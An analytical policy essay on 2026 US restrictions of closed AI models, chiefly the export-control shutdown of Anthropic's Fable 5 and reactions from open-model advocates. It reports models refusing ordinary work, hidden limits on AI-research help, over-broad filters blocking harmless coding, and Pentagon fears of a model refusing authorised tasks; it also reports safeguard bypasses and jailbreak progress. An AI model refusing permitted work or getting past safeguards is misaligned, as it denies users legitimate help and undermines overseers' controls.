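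Gomes's claim that restrictions leave users somewhere less controllable is stronger for closed models than for the open-weight models Gomes discusses. Someone who loses a closed model may download weights that nobody can monitor, while someone who loses an open-weight model may turn to a closed service, which its owner can monitor. Gomes's prediction about dependence could even reverse, because foreign customers who lost an American model might rely less on American cloud companies.

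### Which evidence is about AI models

The chip-smuggling evidence is an analogy. By December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. Gomes also cites researchers who expected buyers to evade controls by smuggling, renting cloud services or using larger numbers of weaker chips.

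The case shows that determined buyers will break an export control, but not how many others gave up or whether the smuggled chips did more damage than legal exports would have. The comparison with weights is also imperfect. A smuggler has to move every chip, while a thief with one copy of a model's weights can make as many more as they like, so leaks would matter more for weights. But the people in the smuggling case were getting the restricted product itself, and the displacement argument is mostly about people who switch to a substitute.

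A Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders covers AI, but it concerns employers' rules rather than governments'. Between March and May 2025, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public generative AI tools despite a ban. This is good evidence that some employees break workplace bans. But an organisation with one such employee counts the same as one with thousands, and the figure combines suspicion with evidence.

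More importantly, those employees could keep using the banned tools because their developers still offered them, so they did not have to find an open-weight model. Nobody can keep using a closed model once its developer turns it off for everyone. Much of the banned use was presumably ordinary office work, so the survey is weak evidence about people who want to cause harm.

By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million public models, and users increasingly published their own adapted versions. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed open-weight models on consumer hardware, where no provider monitors their use. So people who lose access to a closed model can switch to an open-weight one. But this growth happened while closed models were widely available, so restrictions on them can't explain most of it. Better models and easier software seem more likely causes.

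Gomes also answers the objection that poorer countries will catch up as AI gets cheaper. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but Gomes replies that a country able to run someone else's model may still be unable to train its own. For the displacement argument, cheaper computing makes it easier to leave a closed service, but it can also make closed services cheaper, which gives users less reason to leave.

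None of this evidence compares harmful use before and after a restriction. Gomes is fairly careful here, writing that restrictions without supervised alternatives "may displace risks rather than reduce them". The evidence makes some displacement plausible, but gives no good reason to think that the displaced harm usually outweighs the harm prevented.

### A formal model of a rule that backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study how a safety rule could make AI less safe. Their model has a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first sets a minimum safety standard for one or both companies, with strict penalties for breaking it. The creator then invests in the system's safety and performance. The specialist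 improves it further and takes it to market, and the two companies share the revenue.

They find that a weak standard for the specialist alone can leave the final product less safe than no standard at all. The creator moves first and can do less safety work because it knows the specialist will have to meet the standard. If the standard is low, the specialist may make up only part of the difference. A stronger standard that covers both businesses can let each rely on the other to do its share. Safety and performance can then both improve enough to leave both businesses better off.

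The model is useful for showing that regulation can backfire, but the mechanism differs from displacement because nobody in the model switches from a closed system to an open one or sets out to misuse either. The result is also a problem for some defenders of openness, such as Howard and Ng, who wanted governments to regulate applications and leave the underlying models alone. Roughly that arrangement backfires in the model when the standard is weak. The model does not show that a strong rule for applications would fail.

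### When displacement outweighs the benefit

The condition for a restriction to backfire through displacement can be put in a short formula. Set the harm that people did with a closed model before the restriction at 1, and suppose that the restriction ends all use of that model. Three quantities then determine the result:

- *d* is the fraction of harmful use that moves elsewhere.
- *r* is the harm that each unit of moved use does, compared with the harm it did before.
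- *s* is the harm from extra model releases that the restriction causes, as a share of the original harm.

Total harm afterwards is d × r + s, so the restriction backfires if this exceeds 1. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the formula works.

| d | r | s | Harm afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.60 | falls by 40% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.10 | rises by 10% |
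| 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.35 | rises by 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | falls by 55% |

In the first row, harmful use becomes 50% more damaging when it moves, but the restriction still reduces total harm because most harmful use stops. In the second, extra releases cause the same restriction to increase total harm. Without extra releases, a restriction can increase harm only when r is greater than 1, because d cannot exceed 1. Someone who expects harm to rise must therefore believe either that the people who move become more dangerous or that the restriction leads to harmful releases.

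The easiest mistake is to measure d across all users. Suppose a closed model has 1,000 users, 10 of whom cause harm, in equal amounts, and 400 users move to open-weight models after a restriction. If 9 of the 10 harmful users are among those 400, d is 0.9, and if only 1 is, d is 0.1. With r at 1.5 and s at 0, harm rises by 35% in the first case and falls by 85% in the second, although the overall usage figures are the same.

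Time also matters, especially for s. A restriction might last a month, while weights that a developer publishes in response stay available permanently. If a release adds harm equal to 5% of the closed model's monthly total each month for two years, the added harm is 1.2 times that of the restricted month, so the restriction would backfire even if no harmful user moved. The calculation should include only releases that would not have happened otherwise. It should also account for releases that a restriction delays or weakens by blocking distillation, which could make s negative.

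The loss of safeguards and monitoring raises r, while any loss of capability lowers it. Similarly, *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a 2026 newsletter article, argues that the tight limits on access to Anthropic's Mythos model can work only while Mythos keeps a meaningful lead over the best open-weight alternative and the government keeps applying informal pressure. The article rates DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro below the frontier on tests of cyber ability but close to it on long coding tasks. By that assessment, a cyberattacker would lose more capability by switching to V4-Pro than an ordinary programmer would, and r for cyberattacks could be below 1 while that difference lasted.

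## February to July 2026: the US government restricts closed models

The 2025 rule left people free to use closed models through an app or a programming interface. In 2026, the Trump administration began to limit that use, starting with the government's own use. Anthropic was the first company affected, in a dispute that began over a military contract.

### The supply-chain designation

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the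 US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that national security depended on it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth then formally designated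 Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

This kind of designation lets the government exclude a supplier that might expose it to spying or sabotage. The Pentagon ended its own deals with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and told its other suppliers not to subcontract work to the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Ordinary customers could still use every Claude model sold to the public.

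Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of them, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The Pentagon's risk assessment had relied on the claim that Anthropic had hidden access to its models once they were running in military systems. By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It still argued that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views.

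In April, the federal appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during a war. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided whether to do so by November 20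 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Hegseth's warning is a military version of the worry about depending on one supplier. The ordinary remedy was to buy from someone else, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The wider bans went well beyond that. People who worry about concentrated power could reasonably object both to a private company setting limits on what an elected government could do with a model and to the government using its size as a customer to punish that company.

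### June 9 to 12: release and shutdown

In the first week of June, the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Miller, 2026). The administration took a milder approach in an executive order Trump signed on June 2, which told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing powerful new models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use, according to S&P Global (2026). A White House official later said the order ruled out any mandatory licensing.

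Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that on the day of the release, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute said his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak gets around a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks.

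At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence to send either model abroad or to give any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government did not publish the directive, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on June 16.

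The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff as well as its customers. That night the company turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available, as it told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This matters for the displacement argument because someone who lost Fable 5 could switch to another closed model from the same company without downloading anything.

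### How serious the security concern was

The concern came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers. Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly spoke to senior officials before the order. But Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

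*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the fullest public version of the government's case, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior adviser on AI. Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail in a way that made a cyber weapon usable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

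Anthropic called the finding narrow and minor. It argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the standard used to recall Fable 5 would stop nearly every new release. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several weaker models found the same software flaws in its tests, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot. If so, an attacker could have downloaded a model that did what the Amazon report described, and that finding added almost no risk.

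But the government had reason to worry about more than that one finding. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. A minor bypass may suggest that a more serious one is possible, and the British result also suggested this. Anthropic replied that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, and that it had combined several defences to detect and stop any attack that succeeded. It also said that government testers had judged the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

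The government has published neither its evaluation nor the Amazon report, and Anthropic had a large commercial interest in playing the problem down. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about the particular finding. The likelihood of a worse bypass is much harder to judge.

Kessler said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing models. But in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the episode. CAISI did test Anthropic's safeguards at some stage, so the order may not have covered everything, but outsiders cannot tell how much testing came before the letter.

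### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Under the export regulations, the Commerce Department can tell a particular company, privately and in writing, that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

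The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the legal concept of a deemed export. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats that as an export to India, even if the code never leaves the building. Showing it to a US citizen or permanent resident is not a deemed export.

The main legal difficulty is that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. A person who uses Fable 5 gets answers but never sees the weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. If using a model is not a release, the department had no authority to cut off foreigners living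 in the United States.

The department would probably answer that distillation turns access into a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, where the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable 5 a controlled release.

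The comparison may be a little unfair to the department, because distillation can happen on an industrial scale. Anthropic had just accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. But officials justified the order by citing the risk of cyberattacks, not distillation.

The provisions Lutnick cited also did not clearly fit the letter. One concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries and did not specify which military-intelligence use the models served. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, asked whether the department had followed the consultation process attached to that power.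 Kessler later said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government, calling its authority "plausible". He thought a control on weights would be the easiest to defend, but such a control would affect only foreign employees who handle the weights, and might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. The department might also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, for instance if they help someone develop a controlled hacking tool. That argument would support limits on certain answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. Rozenshtein noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

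The 2025 control on weights would not have solved the problem, because Anthropic's customers never received weights. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23, but the department withdrew the controls a week later.

### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued for nearly two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. More than 100 US companies and agencies were on the list. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

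For the next few days, the government allowed chosen institutions to use the more dangerous version while the public could use neither version. This looks a lot like the imbalance Jeremy Howard predicted in 2023, when he argued that licensing would leave the full power of AI with insiders. The government could reply that it wanted defenders to have the model first so they could fix their systems before attackers caught up. Anthropic had used the same reasoning in April, when it gave an earlier version of Mythos only to selected partners.

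The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Access to Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved partners. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases and sent blocked requests to an older model. The filter also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests, and some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The repair does not show how dangerous the fault was, because Anthropic needed to satisfy the government either way.

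Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, tell them about serious jailbreaks and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and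 they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI began a preview on June 26 with about 20 partners. The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) used softer wording, saying that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. It also said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, defenders and foreign partners. Roytburg and Nolan wrote in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) that OpenAI supplied names and officials gave feedback.

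CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the general public on July 9. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light", a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said testing was voluntary and companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

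### An informal licensing system

Many observers did not believe this. Ball said the United States had an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. In *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (2026), Kahn wrote that officials were apparently making up the rules as they went.

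OpenAI limited its preview without being ordered to, but it had just watched the government take a rival's best models off the market, so its case is weak support for the White House. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order. A company that expects an export control if it declines has a limited choice, even if the government never issues it a licence.

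Transformer went further and argued that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too, and used an export control because it knew Anthropic would have to shut the model down completely. This reading fits the official's remark about keeping the model locked down and the reports that the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release. But the letter restricted only foreign access, and nobody has published direct evidence of what Lutnick intended.

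The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Congress had passed no law for this situation, the voluntary framework was not ready, and officials believed hundreds of millions of people could access a model whose safeguards might fail. Writing a formal rule would have taken much longer than the 18 days the controls lasted. Kessler said he expected more rules on model releases, though he doubted more regulation "equates to more national security". By early July the government was reportedly working with the leading laboratories on voluntary cybersecurity standards, which would give companies a clearer idea of what officials would accept.

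Most critics objected that the government had acted without published criteria or a clear way to appeal. They did not deny that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said in its statement on the day of the shutdown that governments should have this power, and Dario Amodei had called for it a few days earlier. Critics also feared favouritism, because the first company affected was Anthropic, which the administration was already fighting in court. Hegseth added to that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

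The four House members asked whether other public models had the same worrying ability, "including open weight models, that remain unrestricted". Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off within hours, which no developer can do with weights it has already published.

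## March to July 2026: how open-model developers and advocates read the restrictions

People who build or promote open-weight models quickly said that the shutdown of Fable 5 proved their point. They agreed much less about whether the government had been wrong to act, and about whether open models would benefit or be restricted next.

### Lambert and Ball in March

Nathan Lambert builds open models at the nonprofit institute Ai2 and writes the newsletter Interconnects. In March, as the Pentagon was formally designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, he discussed the consequences with Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*. Both opposed the designation. Lambert began with two common, opposing worries: that people who rely on a closed model can lose it, and that a military refused by a closed company can use an open model for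 anything.

Ball thought the dispute would probably help open models greatly in the long run. He expected people to depend on AI for much of daily life, including speech, and governments to want control of it for both good and bad reasons. He saw open weights as the "insurance policy" against that control. Foreign officials had already told him they feared that an American president angry with, say, Brazil might turn off public services that ran on American models. The treatment of Anthropic gave American companies a similar reason to worry. A government can regulate any commercial relationship, so some buyers would want a model that did not involve one.

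Both men were much less sure about the supply of open models than about the demand for them. Companies sometimes give away one product to make another more valuable, but Lambert pointed out that nobody had done this with something that might cost a trillion dollars to make. Ai2 had a budget of about $100 million, and he could see its models slipping behind the frontier. He also thought the weights were becoming a smaller part of what users need. Turning a very large model into something like Claude might take specialised software and hardware costing $100,000 a day.

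They considered who might pay: a billionaire, a group of mid-sized technology companies, or sovereign wealth and pension funds. Ball thought a global consortium would be bad for the world, but he admitted that the government's conduct made one more likely. He was optimistic about open models in the long run but fairly pessimistic about the next five years, because the closed American companies had advantages in computing, data and talent that would compound.

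Ball said that anyone who cared only about open source should want the designation to be as broad as possible. Lambert called that a rough thing to hope for. Neither wanted all models to become cheap commodities. Ball most feared that a frightened government would nationalise the leading laboratories, though he thought American institutions were probably too chaotic to do it. Most of the reactions to the June order were also about demand, and few included a better answer to Lambert's question about money.

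### Access that can vanish overnight

Founders complained first about reliability. Oren Michels of Barndoor AI said a product becomes much less reliable if it depends entirely on one frontier model that can suddenly disappear, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, said losing Fable 5 made him realise it was "almost like a drug" and see open source as an alternative. The Information heard from developers and executives who felt burned after building on Fable 5. Lambert and the AI company Cohere were among those on X who concluded that it matters to own the systems one depends on, according to AINews (2026).

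In *Fable disappeared overnight*, the developer Kew summarized the lesson as "access is not ownership". He advised companies to identify where they depended on a single hosted model, test an open-weight alternative on real work, and set up their software so that they could switch models by editing a setting.

The immediate damage was probably smaller than some of this suggests. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had probably built much that depended on it, and Anthropic's older models kept running. The loss of confidence seems more important than the loss of the model. Companies could also follow Kew's last piece of advice by using a second closed supplier, and Michels said that no large company now buys from only one. Having two closed American suppliers would have been enough protection on June 12, but it would help less if the government restricted both, which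 looked more plausible after the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

Cost makes the founders' motives harder to determine, since a company that switched to open models in June may already have been planning to. In the same week as the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that came close to the best closed ones on several tests. Kew cites a developer who asked GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 to build the same web page and could not tell the results apart. GLM-5.2 cost six cents and Claude cost 49. The Information also gave cost as a reason for the interest in open models, and reported that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, was experimenting with Chinese ones and thereby keeping its AI spending flat as usage rose.

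Mengad dismissed worries about Chinese models as more emotional than rational. He has a good point about data, because a developer in China doesn't receive any from a model that someone else runs on their own hardware. But the model could still have faults or biases that its developer trained into it.

### Blame for Anthropic as well

Andrew Ng's letter of June 2026 described two displays of power within two weeks, the first by Anthropic. The company had released Fable 5 with hidden limits that weakened its answers to requests for help developing advanced language models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Willison (2026), writing the day before the government's order, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this kind of refusal entirely. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, AI researchers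 saw the hidden limits as an attempt to hamper open-source research and centralise power in private companies.

Ng accepted that some of Fable 5's restrictions, such as those on hacking and biological weapons, seemed well justified, but he thought the restriction on AI research used safety to hold back competitors. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. He added that the AI industry rests on research that others gave away, including the paper by his former team at Google that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Anthropic had also started keeping Fable users' data for 30 days. These sudden changes made developers doubt whether they could safely build on any single closed provider.

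The complaint about secrecy is strong, and Anthropic more or less conceded it. The visible limit is harder to judge, because a company might impose it either because it sincerely thought faster AI research was dangerous or because it wanted to slow its rivals. Ng's complaint about data also leaves out a security reason. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) notes that Anthropic wanted the records so that it could spot attacks on its safeguards after the fact.

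Ng also held Anthropic partly responsible for the export controls, arguing that a company that markets itself through fear makes such controls more likely. He quoted Sam Altman's joke that Anthropic was announcing a bomb and selling the shelter for $100 million. Ng opposed the controls and did not think Anthropic had built anything like a bomb.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, made the same complaint about what he called "doom marketing" but criticized the government less. In Bloomberg Technology's *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026), he said on June 29 that Washington's attempt to learn what these models could do was "not unfair overall". He reasoned that outsiders cannot easily find that out through an API and that the companies involved were large enough to cope with regulation. He asked only that the government not extend the same burdens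 to start-ups and universities.

Yann LeCun opposed the order. At a Paris trade fair on June 18, he compared it to a medieval ban on the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He said he was for safety but against blocking the spread of knowledge. Three of the best-known advocates of open models therefore disagreed about the order itself, although all three regarded closed models as part of the problem.

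Other critics of the order mainly wanted the closed models back. AI Village, a group of AI security specialists, helped draft an open letter on June 14 that asked the government to reconsider and to regulate more transparently. The group's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) accepts that states have a right to regulate their companies. The technology commentator Dare Obasanjo, whom Tsai quotes, called export controls "totally reasonable" if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic said, but thought that barring Anthropic's own foreign staff looked more like retaliation.

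### Sovereignty and the comparison with chips

Ng expected the order to push other countries towards alternatives, and cited two cases where a threat to supply had done so. Chinese chipmaking had progressed slowly for decades, then sped up when the United States limited China's access to foreign chips. American efforts to find other sources of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need, accelerated when China threatened to withhold them.

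Many others made the same prediction within days. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, expected a "massive boost" to open models and to national AI projects. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, called for a more independent and open Europe and treated the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Companies also saw a sales opportunity. Lawfare reported that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as having frontier ability without the export-control risk, and that Palantir, an American defence contractor, was telling customers abroad to use open weights so that they could "control their fate".

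In a post on Hugging Face's forum, *A Blockade on Knowledge. After June 12, Nothing Will Be the Same*, philip-rey (2026) took the argument further, claiming that the United States had restricted Fable 5 by nationality rather than by risk, since similar abilities remained available in rival models. philip-rey concluded from this that Americans would also keep any future human-level AI to themselves. The first claim is a fair criticism of Lutnick's letter. The conclusion is much less secure, because Americans lost access to Fable 5 too and the government lifted the controls after 18 days.

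Around June 20, commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued about whether the chip controls had backfired. One said they had, citing Huawei's progress in making its own chips. Another replied that China asks at every meeting for the controls to be relaxed, which suggests that they hurt. A third thought both could be true, with the controls slowing China for some years but prompting investment that helps it later. If so, Ng's precedents, including the chip controls, are useful evidence of what countries will try to do, but little evidence of how soon they will succeed. Ng left open whether they would manage to train frontier models.

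One difference between models and chips strengthens his case. A country that loses access to chips has to build factories, whereas a country that lost Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2 the same day. Another difference weakens it, because training a frontier model would take many advanced chips, whose export the United States also restricts. In mid-2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so a country that couldn't train its own would depend on Chinese companies to publish the next version.

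In a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun described his plan for Project Tapestry, a confederation that would train a shared model. Each partner would train on its own data, on its own machines if it has them, and send the others only the resulting parameters, so the data would never leave the country. Anyone could fine-tune the finished model for a language, a business or a set of political values. People from several European countries, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates came to a first workshop in May, along with the main chipmakers.

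LeCun's reason for wanting this is a version of the concentration argument that is more about information than access. He expects people to get almost everything they read through AI assistants. He argues that no assistant is free of bias, so having only a handful of American and Chinese ones would threaten democracy, just as having only a handful of newspapers would. Open weights seem well suited to this problem because people can change how a model answers without training a new one.

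Tapestry partly addresses Lambert's worry about supply, since its partners bring their own resources. LeCun conceded that the language models countries had built for themselves were good but not great, and said that people will use the best system available. If he is right, a shared model has to come close to the frontier before it gives anyone much independence. In March, after attending a summit in India, Ball had warned that it would be a bad bet for the country to build its economy on open models below the frontier.

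### Open models as a way around the controls

Some people hoped that open models would make the controls pointless. The Hacker News discussion began with an article comparing Fable 5 to PGP, an encryption program that the US government had failed to keep inside the country in the 1990s. Several commenters objected that PGP was a small program anyone could copy, while Fable 5 was a service its owner could switch off. One of them noted that the comparison would hold for a Chinese open-weight model of the same strength. The government could list such a model as a controlled technology, but this would mostly hinder American companies that wanted to use it. A user called trollbridge could not think of "anything better" than such a release, according to a copy of the Hacker News thread that includes user names.

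Another commenter argued, much as Jeremy Howard had in 2023, that either powerful people alone have the strongest models, or everyone else can use them too and keep the powerful in check.

Others in the thread disagreed. One, who claimed familiarity with AI-assisted attacks, said that abilities once limited to governments were now available to almost anyone. Another expected the most capable models to require identity and background checks, and approved, because a model that could design an airborne form of rabies should not give the design to anyone who asks. An opponent of the order replied that a rule based on nationality would not help, since some terrorists are American. That seems right about the June order, but the argument is awkward for anyone who wants the same model published, because publication would make it available to terrorists of any nationality.

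A reader of Tsai's blog wrote that Anthropic's models kept refusing ordinary work, whereas GLM-5.2 would examine almost any software project for half an hour and return a long list of exploitable flaws. The reader thought this was how a model should behave, because programmers have to find flaws before they can fix them. This is one anonymous account, but it describes a defender turning to an open-weight model for the kind of work Fable 5's filters were blocking, and an attacker could do the same.

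### Fear that open models come next

Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, warned in May that regulation might close the market to open models. His P3 Institute essay, *From Open Source Software to Open Source Strategy*, is mostly a history of companies that gave technology away to weaken a stronger rival, as Google did to Apple with Android. Gurley thought Chinese developers were doing this to OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that the two companies could not beat open models on price, so they had a strong incentive to lobby against them in Washington by presenting Chinese models as a security threat.

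Gurley's evidence was that two House committees had written to Airbnb and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, to ask about their use of Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and Anysphere had built a model on Moonshot's Kimi. Gurley expected such inquiries to lead to restrictions or a ban. He predicted that Americans would then be left with two or three closed suppliers, and that about six billion people elsewhere would use Chinese models by 2030.

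The June order doesn't fit this account very well. The government first restricted the companies that Gurley expected to benefit from regulation, and the House letters were only requests for information. But a restricted company has a new reason to want its competitors restricted too. Obasanjo thought OpenAI and Anthropic would inevitably lobby for a ban on Chinese models, much as carmakers had won tariffs on Chinese electric cars, but expected cloud companies such as Microsoft to oppose this lobbying because they make money by hosting those models.

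Gurley's own history includes a case in which openness did not prevent concentrated power. Android was open, but Google regained control of it by allowing its app store, maps and email only on phones that carried an approved version. Gurley blames the lack of a neutral body to run the project. A company that controlled the harness around an open-weight model could do something similar.

Before he left Meta at the end of 2025, LeCun accused Anthropic of using fear to shut out open competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, then advising the White House, made a similar charge. In June 2026, Sacks defended the export order partly by arguing that Anthropic itself had called Mythos a weapon. The government was now acting partly on warnings that open-model advocates had dismissed as marketing.

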